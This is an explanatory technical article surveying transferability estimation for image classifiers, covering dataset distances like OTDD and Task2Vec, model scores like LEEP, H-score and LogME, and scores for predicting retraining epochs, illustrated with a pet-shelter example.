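P2L found the best source for nine of the 14 datasets. On average it beat choosing the largest source, but most of the gain came from birds and flowers, and on birds it doubled the accuracy. On ten datasets, the two methods' accuracies were within about 1% of each other. Always choosing ImageNet was harder to beat, with P2L doing better on five datasets, worse on four and the same on five. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used only one random seed, so some of the small differences may be noise.

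The P2L results again show that a correlation can be a poor guide to whether a method will pick the best source. P2L missed the best source for a dataset of textures, where the Spearman coefficient was highest (0.95), but found it for German traffic signs, where the coefficient was lowest (0.52).

Scoring all 17 sources for the texture dataset took 65 seconds on one GPU, compared with 12 hours for a single training run. The 65 seconds exclude training the sources and tuning $k$, but the volunteer would not have to repeat either.

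Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of a larger but more mixed source. They merged a 22,000-class version of ImageNet with a large set of scene images, and compared a model trained on the merged data with one trained on ordinary ImageNet, using 71 small datasets that customers had uploaded to a cloud service. The ordinary ImageNet model tended to do better on datasets close to ImageNet, and the merged one on datasets further away. The shelter's photographs are close to ImageNet, so a larger source might not help the shelter.

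### Adding the labels

Suppose the shelter labels the same photographs twice, once by breed and once by whether the animal is indoors. A distance based only on the images is zero, but a model trained for one task may be little use for the other. In *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) account for this by adding a distance between labels, and call the result the *optimal transport dataset distance* (OTDD).

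A label such as "beagle" has no position of its own, so they represent it by the whole cloud of images that carry it. The distance between two labels is the cost of moving one cloud onto the other, which is the earth mover's idea applied to the images in two classes. This works even when the datasets have no labels in common. The distance between image $x$ with label $y$ and image $x'$ with label $y'$ is then

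$$d^2 = \|x-x'\|^2 + W^2(y,y')$$

where $W$ is the distance between the labels. The OTDD is the cheapest way to move all the labelled images of one dataset onto those of the other, at these prices.

Computing the exact distance between every pair of clouds would take far too long, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi approximate each cloud by a bell curve with the same mean and spread. This approximation never overestimates the exact distance. With a single feature, the approximate $W^2$ is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If beagles have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and wolves have mean 5 and standard deviation 3, $W^2$ is 9 + 4 = 13. A beagle and a wolf whose photographs are 4 apart have a total distance of √(16 + 13), or about 5.4.

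Even with this shortcut, the calculation compares every source image with every target image. That is about 4.7 billion pairs for ImageNet and the shelter, so the volunteer would use a sample. In tests on handwritten digits, the distance approached a fixed value as the sample size grew.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi compared the OTDD with how well transfer worked between five sets of small black-and-white images: two of digits, one of letters, one of Japanese characters and one of clothes. They trained a small network on each source, kept its early layers fixed and retrained the last three on the target. Transfer reduced error more between closer pairs, and the correlation was strong. Of the other four sets, the letters were the closest to the MNIST digits, closer even than the other set of digits, and they were also the best source for MNIST.

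They also found a strong correlation on colour photographs, but in a narrower test. The only source was a reduced version of ImageNet, with different changes to brightness, contrast and colour, and the only target was CIFAR-10. They also dropped pairs whose accuracy varied too much between runs.

*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) later sped up the calculation by replacing the big matching problem with many one-dimensional ones, which only require sorting. In *RADAR*, Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) compared this faster version with the plain centroid distance in six image settings. They used each distance to predict the gain from adding source images to the target's training set, with a small classifier on fixed features. The faster version's rank correlation with the actual gain was worse than the centroid distance's in three settings, by 0.11 to 0.27,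 and better in the other three, by 0.24 to 0.38. Fine-tuning could give a different result, but these mixed results are a reason to compute the centroid distance alongside any more elaborate one.

OTCE, short for optimal transport-based conditional entropy, treats images and labels as two separate quantities. *Practical Transferability Estimation for Image Classification Tasks* (2021) describes how it works. The cheapest matching between source and target images gives a distance, called the domain difference. The same matching also pairs up labels, and the *conditional entropy* of these pairs measures how uncertain the target label remains once the source label is known:

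$$H(Y_t \mid Y_s) = -\sum_{y_s,\,y_t} P(y_s,y_t)\,\log_2 P(y_t \mid y_s)$$

Suppose the matching pairs images in the same proportions as the wolf and lynx plan above. Every lynx is matched with a cat, so the lynx label leaves no uncertainty about the target label. Five-sixths of the wolves are matched with dogs and one-sixth with cats, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.65 bits. Wolves are 60% of the source, so the average uncertainty is 0.39 bits. It would be 1 bit if the source labels were independent of the target labels.

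The full OTCE score is a weighted sum of the domain difference and the entropy. Finding the weights requires at least three other tasks with known transfer accuracy, and therefore at least three training runs. *Transferability Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Task* (2021), which applies OTCE to labelling every pixel of an image, drops the domain difference and uses only the negative entropy. This avoids the extra training but loses some accuracy.

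Unlike the earth mover's distance and the OTDD, the entropy can change when the source and target are swapped. If the source labels are breeds and the target labels are "cat" and "dog", a good matching leaves no uncertainty about the target label, because the breed determines the species. In the other direction, uncertainty remains because "dog" doesn't determine the breed. This fits the finding that transfer from complex tasks to simple ones is usually easier than the reverse.

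### Task2Vec

Two tasks can use similar images and still need different features. In pet photos, for example, telling breeds apart may depend on the ears and coat, while telling indoors from outdoors depends on the background. In *Task2Vec*, Achille and colleagues describe a task by which parts of a reference network, called the *probe*, matter for it. Their probe was usually a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet.

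Achille and colleagues first retrain the probe's head for the task, then estimate the *Fisher information* of each weight outside the head, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weight changes slightly. The usual calculation draws a label from the network's own predictions for an image, finds the slope of that label's log-probability with respect to the weight, squares it and averages over many images. Because this can be noisy with few images, they instead add random noise to the weights and find how much they can add to each part of the network before its predictions get worse. They then average the values within each *filter*, a group of weights that detects one visual pattern. This represents each task as a vector with one number per filter, however many classes the task has.

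The distance between tasks *a* and *b*, with vectors $F_a$ and $F_b$, is the cosine distance between $F_a/(F_a+F_b)$ and $F_b/(F_a+F_b)$, where the division is done separately for each filter. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so identical tasks have a distance of zero. The division keeps filters with large values from dominating the result. For example, with two filters and vectors (4, 1) and (1, 1), the scaled vectors are (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), and the distance is 0.19.

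This is the symmetric distance. To allow for the advantage of a rich source, the asymmetric version gives credit for complexity:

$$d_{\text{asym}}(a \to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(a,b) - 0.15\, d_{\text{sym}}(a,0)$$

The 0 stands for a trivial task that needs no features, so the last term grows with the complexity of the source. Suppose a small cat dataset is 0.10 from both the shelter's task and the trivial one, while ImageNet is 0.16 from the shelter's task and 0.60 from the trivial one (again, invented numbers). The cat dataset scores 0.085 and ImageNet scores 0.070, so ImageNet ranks as the better source even though it is further from the shelter's task.

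Achille and colleagues tested this by choosing among "expert" networks, most of which they had trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a narrower task. One test used species of animals and plants, and the other a mixture that included clothing. The best expert for each task had an average error of 31.2% in the species test and 22.9% in the mixed one. The table shows how much higher the error was, in relative terms, with each way of choosing:

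| Choice of expert | Species | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +60% | +112% |
| Always plain ImageNet | +30% | +76% |
| Symmetric distance | +43% | +40% |
| Asymmetric distance | +10% | +29% |

On species classification, choosing the closest expert was worse than always using ImageNet, but correcting the distance for complexity made it better. These results come from training a classifier on fixed features, where distance probably matters most. Achille and colleagues also fine-tuned on four tasks, and the expert that Task2Vec chose still did better than ImageNet.

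The choice of probe makes a large difference. In the species test, replacing the ResNet with an older VGG network raised the excess error from 10% to 38%. The amount of data matters too. On the ten tasks with the most images, the ResNet probe had no excess error.

To compute its own vector, the shelter has to train one head and then estimate the Fisher information. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) makes the estimate with less computation by reusing a running average of squared gradients that many training programs already keep. In a test of choosing a dataset to train on before the final task, this method ranked the best candidate higher than the ordinary Fisher estimate did, and both did better than ranking datasets by size. That test appears to have used language tasks, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

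### Measuring transfer directly

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured the similarity between tasks by testing how well features learned for one worked for another, so they didn't have to guess which properties of a dataset matter. They took 26 tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges and naming the type of room, and trained a network for each on the same indoor photographs. Then they froze each network, trained a small new one on its features for each of the other target tasks, and recorded how well it did. For each target, they compared every pair of sources by the share of test images on which one did better than the other, and turned the results into a single table of similarities.

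Because the similarities are measured from actual transfers, they include the effect of direction. Transfer from surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, to depth worked better than the reverse, even though normals can be derived from depth by simple calculus. When Zamir and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on two other datasets, ImageNet and the Places scene dataset, the predicted order still correlated with the actual accuracies, with Spearman coefficients of 0.82 and 0.86 respectively.

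Taskonomy used 47,886 GPU-hours to train about 3,000 transfer networks, some of them combining several sources, or about 16 hours per network. A new target needs its own set of transfers before it can be added to the table. Taskonomy therefore describes transfer well but can't predict it without a lot of compute, since the volunteer would have to train a transfer network for every candidate. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) skips the transfer networks and compares the features of the trained networks directly. That avoids most of the training, but it still needs a network trained on the target task.

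### What the volunteer would need

The measures differ in what she must have before she can use them:

| Measure | Data | Training | Counts source size? | Depends on direction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth mover's distance | Images and labels of both datasets | None | No | No |
| P2L | Images of both datasets | Past transfers, to set $k$ | Yes | Yes |
| OTDD | Images and labels of both datasets | None | No | No |
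| OTCE | Images and labels of both datasets | Three or more past transfers; none for the entropy alone | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Task2Vec | Images and labels of both datasets | One new head per dataset | Partly, through complexity | Yes |
| Taskonomy | Source models and labelled target images | One small network per source | Yes, through the model | Yes |

All of these measures except Taskonomy need the source data, or at least a summary of it. Ding and colleagues list this as the defining requirement of OTCE and its successors. Many models come without their training images, and some of those collections are too large to process even when public. A publisher could help by releasing class averages or a Task2Vec vector, which are tiny by comparison, but the publisher and the user would then have to use the same reference network, because scores from different networks are not comparable. Li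 and colleagues ran into this problem with the earth mover's distance. They couldn't get the JFT network that Cui and colleagues had used, so they had to compute features for new datasets with a different one.

The dataset distances also don't measure how good the downloaded model is. A network trained on ImageNet for five epochs and one trained for a hundred would be the same distance from the shelter's photographs. Achille and colleagues propose a partial fix called Model2Vec, which learns a correction for each model from its results on earlier tasks. It reduced the excess error from 10% to 7% on species and from 29% to 28% on the mixed tasks. It can handle a model whose training data is unknown, but it needs those earlier results. A volunteer who has four downloaded models and no such results has to score the models directly, using her own labelled photographs.

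## Scoring a pretrained model on labelled target images

The volunteer scores her four downloaded models directly by running the shelter's 3,680 labelled photographs through each one once, without changing any weights. For every photograph, she saves the features and, if the model still has its old output layer, the probabilities it assigns to the source labels. All the scores below are calculated from these numbers and the breed labels, so she doesn't need the source images.

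Most of the time needed to score a model is spent passing the images through the network. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) timed a ResNet-50 on aircraft photographs. Scoring took 50 seconds, including 37 seconds to extract the features. Fine-tuning took 161,000 seconds, or nearly two days, so the paper reports a speed-up of more than 3,000 times. But the fine-tuning figure includes a search over 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One run would take about 55 minutes, or about 66 times as long as scoring.

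### Matching source labels to target labels

One of the earliest scores uses only labels. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, considered pairs of tasks that label the same images, such as celebrity photographs labelled with the person's identity and with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They counted how often each pair of labels occurs together and used the counts to compute the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty left about the target label once the source label is known. OTCE later used the same quantity. The *negative conditional entropy* (NCE) is minus this quantity, so its best possible value is zero.

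Tran and colleagues proved that NCE limits how badly head retraining can go. They measure a classifier's *fit* as the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, where 0 is perfect. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) Then

$$\text{fit of the retrained head} \;\geq\; \text{fit of the source model on its own labels} + \text{NCE}$$

If the source model's fit is −0.20 and NCE is −0.30, the best new head reaches a fit of at least −0.50, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.61 for the correct label. This guarantee covers only the training images.

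The shelter's photographs have no ImageNet labels, so the volunteer has no label pairs to count. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the source model's most probable label for each image, but this counts a label with a probability of 51% as much as one with 99%.

Their own score, LEEP (log expected empirical prediction), keeps all the probabilities. Suppose a source model has only two labels, lynx and wolf, and the volunteer runs two cats and two dogs through it (the numbers are invented):

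| Photograph | Lynx | Wolf | Predicted probability of the correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Cat 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Dog 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Dog 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

The two middle columns are the model's output probabilities. They are used to build a table of the probability of each target label given each source label. The lynx probabilities add up to 2.0, of which the cats account for 1.7, so the probability of "cat" given "lynx" is 0.85 and that of "dog" is 0.15. Given "wolf", the probability of "cat" is 0.15 and that of "dog" is 0.85. Weighting the table's "cat" entries by the model's probabilities for the first cat gives a prediction of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. LEEP is the average logarithm of the last column, −0.30. A model that gave every photograph the same probabilities would score −0.69, the logarithm of one half.

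In general, with $\theta(x_i)_z$ for the probability of source label $z$ on image $x_i$, whose true label is $y_i$:

$$\hat P(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_i \theta(x_i)_z}, \qquad \text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_z \hat P(y_i \mid z)\, \theta(x_i)_z$$

The source labels don't have to make sense for the new images. A model trained on vehicles would score just as well if it reliably labelled cats as vans and dogs as lorries.

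### What LEEP's bounds guarantee

LEEP is the fit of an actual classifier, made of the old head followed by the lookup table. If that classifier is among the new heads the volunteer could choose, the best new head must fit the training images at least as well. LEEP is therefore never higher than the fit of the best retrained head. (An ordinary linear head can't copy the lookup classifier exactly, so the proof adds it to the list of candidates. Nguyen and colleagues leave it out in their experiments.)

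The best head can do much better than LEEP suggests. In the example, a table that always turned "lynx" into "cat" and "wolf" into "dog" would give the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for a fit of −0.16 instead of −0.30. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *PACTran* that LEEP's table is not the best-fitting one. They add that LEEP builds and scores the table on the same images, so it behaves more like training accuracy than accuracy on new photographs.

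Nguyen and colleagues also give a lower bound on LEEP, which is NCE plus the average logarithm of the model's top probability for each image. As written, it fails in the example. Every cat's top label is lynx and every dog's is wolf, so NCE is a perfect 0 and the bound is −0.16, but the actual LEEP is a mediocre −0.30. The proof in the appendix to *LEEP* uses the lookup table built from probabilities, whereas NCE counts top labels. With the lookup table in place of NCE, the bound is −0.33 and holds.

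Neither bound is much help with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can leave the features unchanged, so its best fit to the training images is also at least as high as LEEP. But a large network can fit a few thousand photographs almost perfectly from nearly any starting point, so this lower bound holds for good and bad source models alike. Evidence of a link between LEEP and accuracy after fine-tuning therefore has to come from experiments. In ten of the eleven settings where Nguyen and colleagues tried both methods, LEEP's correlation with accuracy was lower for fine-tuning than for head retraining.

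### Measuring how well the features separate the classes

LEEP depends on the features only through the old head. The H-score uses them directly. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, a paper they first presented in 2019, define it as

$$H = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_f^{-1}\, \Sigma_z\right)$$

$\Sigma_f$ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix computed after replacing each photograph's features with the average for its class, which leaves only the differences between classes. The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

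With a single feature, the H-score is the share of the variance that lies between classes. If two cats have values 1 and 3 and two dogs have 5 and 7, the total variance is 5. The class averages are 2 and 6, which have a variance of 4, so the H-score is 0.8. A second feature that copied the first would not raise the score. The maximum H-score is one less than the number of classes, or 36 for the shelter's 37 breeds.

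*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) gives the full measure of transferability as a model's H-score divided by the H-score of the best possible features for the target task. The volunteer can skip the division because the divisor is the same for all four models.

The H-score is unreliable when there are many features and few images. With 2,048 features and 3,680 photographs, random features would score 20 out of 36 on average, because some combination of them will correlate with the breeds by chance. A model with 1,024 random features would score only 10. With at least as many features as photographs, practically every model scores the full 36.

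Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, made up a dataset with 1,000 features and ten classes to measure this error. On small samples the H-score was about 75 times its true value. Their correction, called *shrinkage*, pulls all the variances towards their average:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_f + \alpha\,\sigma I, \qquad H_\alpha = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1}\,(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_z\right)$$

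Here $\sigma$ is the average variance of the features and $I$ is the identity matrix. The amount of shrinkage, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1 and is calculated from the data with a formula. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. Inverting the matrix multiplies the second feature, along with any noise in it, by 100. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the variances become 3.8 and 0.21, and the second feature's multiplier falls to about 5. On the made-up data, the corrected score stayed close to the true value.

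Models also differ in the number of features, so Ibrahim and colleagues first use a random projection to reduce every model's features to the same number, 128 in their tests. With 500 images, 1,000 features and 50 classes, the corrected score took 36 milliseconds to compute, compared with 376 for the original H-score and 185 for LogME. With 5,000 features it was hardly faster than LogME.

LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence) is also based on a linear fit. For each breed, it codes the photographs as 1 for that breed and 0 for all others, and models the code as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Simply choosing the best weights would favour long feature vectors, since extra weights never make the fit worse. You and colleagues instead average the probability of the labels over all possible weights, treating small weights as more likely beforehand. This average is the *evidence*:

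$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\, p(y \mid F, w)\, dw$$

where $F$ holds the features of all the images, $y$ the codes and $w$ the weights. Its logarithm has an exact formula:

$$\log p(y \mid F) = \tfrac12\left[\, n\log\tfrac{\beta}{2\pi} + D\log\alpha - \beta\,\|y-Fm\|^2 - \alpha\,\|m\|^2 - \log|A| \,\right]$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of images and $D$ is the number of features. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly to favour small weights, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The matrix $A$ is $\alpha I + \beta F^{\top}F$, and $m = \beta A^{-1}F^{\top}y$ is the most probable set of weights.

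A small example has one cat coded 1, one dog coded −1, and a single feature with values 1 and −1, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1. With the factor of one half included in each term, the constant is −1.84, the errors subtract 0.11, the size of the weight subtracts 0.22, and the last term, a penalty for flexibility, subtracts 0.55, which gives a total of −2.72. A useless feature that is 0 for both animals gives −2.84. The useful feature scores only slightly higher because two photographs are weak evidence.

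The actual procedure adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in turn, rather than fixing them, until the evidence stops rising, which took You and colleagues no more than three rounds. It then divides the result by the number of images and averages over the classes. In addition, You and colleagues found a way to do the computationally heavy matrix work once for all classes. By their formulas, this would reduce the shelter's arithmetic about 36-fold.

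LogME values can be very close together even when the models' fine-tuned accuracies differ by several percentage points. Kaichao You and colleagues scored four models on aircraft photographs, and the values ranged only from 0.934 to 0.950, while the fine-tuned accuracies ranged from 81.7% to 88.1%.

Both the H-score and LogME use squared error, whereas most classifiers are trained on the logarithm of the correct label's probability. *PACTran* points out that the two losses give similar solutions only when images and labels are weakly related, which is rare in practice. The PACTran scores use the logarithm instead. The version that needs only features has to train a head by gradient steps, so it is less simple than LogME.

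### Nearest neighbours and a trained head

Two other scores are ordinary accuracies. One is the *nearest-neighbour score*, which requires no training. In *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025) split the target training set 80–20, which for the shelter gives 2,944 reference photographs and 736 test photographs. Each test photograph gets the most common label among the *k* reference photographs with the most similar features, and the score is the share of correct labels. Sorkhei and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between feature vectors. They use *k* = 200 but found that the choice of *k* made little difference.

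This score avoids LEEP's problem of building and testing a table on the same images, because the test photographs are not used to choose the labels. It is still somewhat noisy, since an accuracy of 90% on 736 test photographs has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Sorkhei and colleagues also compute the score for the same network with random weights, and use the relative difference between the two scores to predict how much pretraining will help. If the pretrained features score 80% and the random ones 8%, the predicted gain is (80 − 8)/80 = 0.9. The 8% is not a forecast of accuracy after training from scratch, because it comes from a network that hasn't been trained.

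Training a linear head on the saved features is the slower reference method. The volunteer could use the same 80–20 split, try a few strengths of weight decay, and record the accuracy on the held-out photographs. A head for 37 breeds and 2,048 features has 75,813 parameters, and training it on saved features requires no further passes through the network. *SHiFT* (2022), a paper on a search engine for pretrained models, notes that many researchers regard linear accuracy as the standard way to rank models for a task. It treats several of the faster scores as approximations to that accuracy.

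Nearest neighbours are slightly worse than a linear head at choosing models. In *Which Model to Transfer? Finding the Needle in the Growing Haystack* (2020), they did worse on half of the datasets and equally well on the rest. A likely reason is that a head can learn to ignore features that don't help distinguish breeds, while cosine similarity includes them all.

If the volunteer plans to retrain only the head, linear accuracy is almost exactly what she wants to know. For full fine-tuning, it is another proxy, and *SHiFT* warns that choosing a model by it can lead to relatively high regret.

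### What fine-tuning can change

All these scores describe the features before fine-tuning changes them. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) argue in *Occam's model* that fitting a linear classifier misses this, because small changes to the features can have a large effect on accuracy.

Suppose model A reaches 85% with a linear head and model B reaches 75%. An earlier layer of B might respond to the shape of the ears, but the last layer might discard that information because it wasn't useful for the source task. A few epochs of fine-tuning could restore it and put B ahead. B's final features would look the same if it had never detected ears. The volunteer can partly check for this with the H-score or LogME, which Ibrahim and colleagues note also work on features from earlier layers. NCE and LEEP don't, because they need the source labels.

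A pretrained model's accuracy with a linear head can be a poor guide to its accuracy after fine-tuning. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports that the two were "largely *uncorrelated*" for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. With a linear head on ImageNet, a large masked autoencoder reached 75.8%, and a network of the same size trained contrastively reached 77.6%. Contrastive training teaches a model to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Comparing linear accuracies is therefore riskiest when the candidates were pretrained in different ways.

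A high linear accuracy is still more informative than a low one. If a new head reaches 90% on held-out photographs, the volunteer can get about 90% without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning usually improves on that. A low linear accuracy doesn't mean that accuracy will stay low after fine-tuning.

Some newer scores simulate how fine-tuning changes the features. The survey by Ding, Jiang and colleagues calls them *dynamic*, as opposed to *static* scores such as LEEP and the H-score. SFDA, for example, first transforms the features to push the classes further apart, and PED moves them as if they were particles settling into a state of low energy. The survey also counts LogME as dynamic because it fits a linear model, but LogME doesn't change the features, and You and colleagues, who introduced it, describe it as a measure of static ones. SFDA and PED can still only estimate the effect of fine-tuning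 from the features as they were before it.

### Small datasets, unequal classes and missing heads

The scores have different weaknesses, so the best choice depends partly on the volunteer's data:

| Score | Few images per class | More features than images | No source-label head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCE and LEEP | Lookup table becomes unreliable | No direct effect | Not available |
| H-score | Much too high | Same maximum for nearly every model | Works |
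| H-score with shrinkage | Stable | Works, after projection if models differ in length | Works |
| LogME | Averaging over weights limits overfitting | Works | Works |
| Nearest neighbours | Needs a smaller *k* | Works, but irrelevant features add noise | Works |
| Linear head | Can overfit, and the test set is small | Needs weight decay | Works |

The usual *k* = 200 is too large for small datasets. With 250 photographs, the reference set has exactly 200, so every test photograph has the same neighbours and gets the same label. Rare classes can be misclassified even in larger datasets. If a breed has only 20 reference photographs and a similar-looking breed has 80, the common breed can win the vote even when the 20 closest neighbours all belong to the correct breed.

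The number of classes and their sizes also shift most of the scores. The table below gives the value for a useless model, one that produces the same output for every photograph, assuming plenty of images:

| Score | Two equal classes | Two classes, 95% and 5% | 37 equal classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCE and LEEP | −0.69 | −0.20 | −3.61 |
| H-score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LogME | −0.73 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
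| Accuracy | 50% | 95% | 2.7% |

A LEEP of −0.30 was respectable for the two cats and two dogs, but it would be poor if 95% of the animals were dogs. As the number of classes increases, LEEP falls and LogME rises. These effects don't change the ranking of the volunteer's four models, which are all scored on the same photographs and breeds, but they matter when comparing scores across different target tasks.

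For that case, Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the entropy of the target labels, $H(Y)$:

$$\text{normalised LEEP} = 1 + \frac{\text{LEEP}}{H(Y)}$$

A useless model now scores 0 whatever the class sizes, and the cat and dog example scores 1 − 0.30/0.69 = 0.57. The correction was only partly successful in a test on tasks with 2 to 100 classes, where it changed LEEP's correlation with accuracy relative to guessing from negative to positive for one network but not for another.

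NCE and LEEP need a classification head, so they can't score models trained without labels, such as masked autoencoders and contrastive models. A head with too few labels is also a problem. A model trained on CIFAR-10 has one label for cats and one for dogs, so its LEEP score could be low on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds even if its features separated the breeds well.

N-LEEP, a variant of LEEP, avoids both problems by making its own source labels. It compresses the features to fewer dimensions, fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to them, and uses each photograph's cluster probabilities in place of the old head's output. The rest of the calculation is the same as for LEEP, so N-LEEP still tests its lookup table on the photographs used to build it. It is also not a safe default for choosing among models, since Singh and colleagues found that how well it and the other scores they tested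 ranked models changed with the set of candidates.

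## Estimating the number of epochs from a similarity score

Researchers designed most of the scores in the last section to rank models by accuracy, but the volunteer also wants to know how many epochs each model will need. *LEEP* includes an early test of whether such a score can help estimate that number. Nguyen and colleagues made small target tasks from CIFAR-100, each with five random classes and 50 images per class. On each task, they trained one network from scratch for 100 epochs and used its final test accuracy as a baseline. They then fine-tuned a pretrained network on the same images and tracked how far its test accuracy was below or above that baseline.

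To reduce noise, they divided the range of LEEP scores into five equal intervals and averaged the curves of the tasks in each. The average curves for higher intervals crossed the line sooner and rose further above it. This pattern held for both a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. It also held for tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. In every interval, fine-tuning reached the line in far fewer epochs than training from scratch.

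Individual tasks vary a lot around these averages. On the same small CIFAR-100 tasks, LEEP's correlation with the accuracy of individual fine-tuned models was 0.76 for the ImageNet network and only 0.40 for the CIFAR-10 one. Nguyen and colleagues don't report LEEP's correlation with the number of epochs, so it's hard to say how well LEEP would predict the training time for a single task.

The accuracy to beat, which is the final accuracy of a network trained from scratch, also differs between tasks. If that network ends at 50% on one task and 80% on another, a fine-tuned model that gets 60% on both after two epochs has beaten it only on the first. Beating it early can therefore mean that the pretrained features are useful or that the network trained from scratch did badly. Each curve also compares one source model across many target tasks, whereas the volunteer has one target task and four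 models.

The number of epochs that pretraining saves also depends on the amount of target data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), a study of language models that write code, found that fine-tuning on its smallest dataset took a fifth to a half as many epochs as training from scratch. On large datasets, the two took about the same number. The LEEP test used at most 250 training images per task, and pretraining should save the most time on datasets that small.

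### When the classes stay the same and the images change

A group at North Carolina State University has studied training cost more directly, in work the university presents as a method for predicting the cost of updating a model. The group began with a narrower problem than the volunteer's. Suppose the shelter already has a working breed classifier and then buys a camera that takes blurrier photographs. The breeds are the same, but the model needs some retraining, and the shelter wants to know how much.

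In *Aggregate Representation Measure for Predictive Model Reusability*, Sangarya, Bradford and Kim (2024) run the old and new images through the model and record how strongly each filter responds. They then use the earth mover's distance to measure how far the distribution of responses has moved in each layer. The average over the layers is the aggregate representation measure (ARM).

The same three researchers developed a more elaborate score, PreIndex, in *Estimating Environmental Cost Throughout Model's Adaptive Life Cycle* (Sangarya, Bradford and Kim, 2024). It requires a clean copy of every changed image and has three parts:

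1. For each pair of clean and changed images, measure how far the responses move in every layer, and average over layers and pairs. Call this *p*.
2. Group the changed images into clusters by their features and measure how badly the clusters match the true classes. Call this *q*. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for random clusters.
3. If the noise changes a few pixels a lot, as "salt-and-pepper" specks do, reduce the score, because models adapt to such noise more easily than their responses suggest.

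For blur and other noise that affects the whole image, PreIndex is simply *p* + *q*. For specks it is

$$\text{PreIndex} = \frac{p+q}{1+(p+q)\,s} - \bar{s}$$

where $s$ is the rescaled standard deviation of the pixel differences between clean and noisy images, and $\bar{s}$ is its average over all strengths of that kind of noise. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.4, $s$ = 0.5 and $\bar s$ = 0.1 (invented numbers), the score is 0.6 for blur and 0.6/1.3 − 0.1 = 0.36 for specks.

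Sangarya and colleagues tested PreIndex with six kinds of noise at nine strengths, and counted the epochs each model needed to reach a fixed test accuracy. Across eleven combinations of network and dataset, the Pearson correlation between score and epochs ranged from 0.61 to 0.77, and the Spearman correlation from 0.62 to 0.93. The correction for specks would be awkward to use, because the shelter would have to decide which kind of noise its camera produces and would have only one strength of noise to average over. It would also have no clean copy of each blurry photograph.

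RESQUE removes the need for pairs. For each class, Sangarya and Kim average the features of the original images and, separately, those of the changed images. They then measure the angle between the two averages:

$$\text{RESQUE}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \arccos\!\left(\frac{\mu_c \cdot \mu'_c}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu'_c\|}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ in the original images and $\mu'_c$ is the average in the changed ones. Suppose the average for cats moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3) and the average for dogs from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The cosine for cats is 24/25, an angle of 0.28 radians. The angle for dogs is zero because their average gets longer without changing direction. The score is 0.14 radians, or about eight degrees. Computing the score takes one pass of each dataset through the network and no training.

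Sangarya and Kim trained three networks and then retrained each on images with three kinds of noise at ten strengths, which gives 30 points per network:

| Network and dataset | Pearson, score and epochs | Spearman, score and epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| VGG16, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.93 | 0.92 |

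(A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.)

These correlations are high, but the 30 points are not independent because they form three series in which the noise gets steadily stronger. Stronger noise takes longer to learn, so any quantity that rises with the noise will correlate with epochs. One candidate is the accuracy the model loses on the new images before retraining, which the shelter could measure by running labelled photographs through the model once. Sangarya and Kim don't report comparing the angle with this loss of accuracy, so it isn't clear that the angle adds anything.

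The relationship between the angle and the number of epochs also depends on the network. In the charts, the scores run from roughly 0.06 to 0.18 for ResNet-18 and from 0.004 to 0.014 for VGG16. VGG16's largest score is less than a quarter of ResNet-18's smallest, yet VGG16 needed about 40 to 80 epochs. The two networks had different datasets, which may explain part of this, but a line fitted to ResNet-18 would be useless for VGG16.

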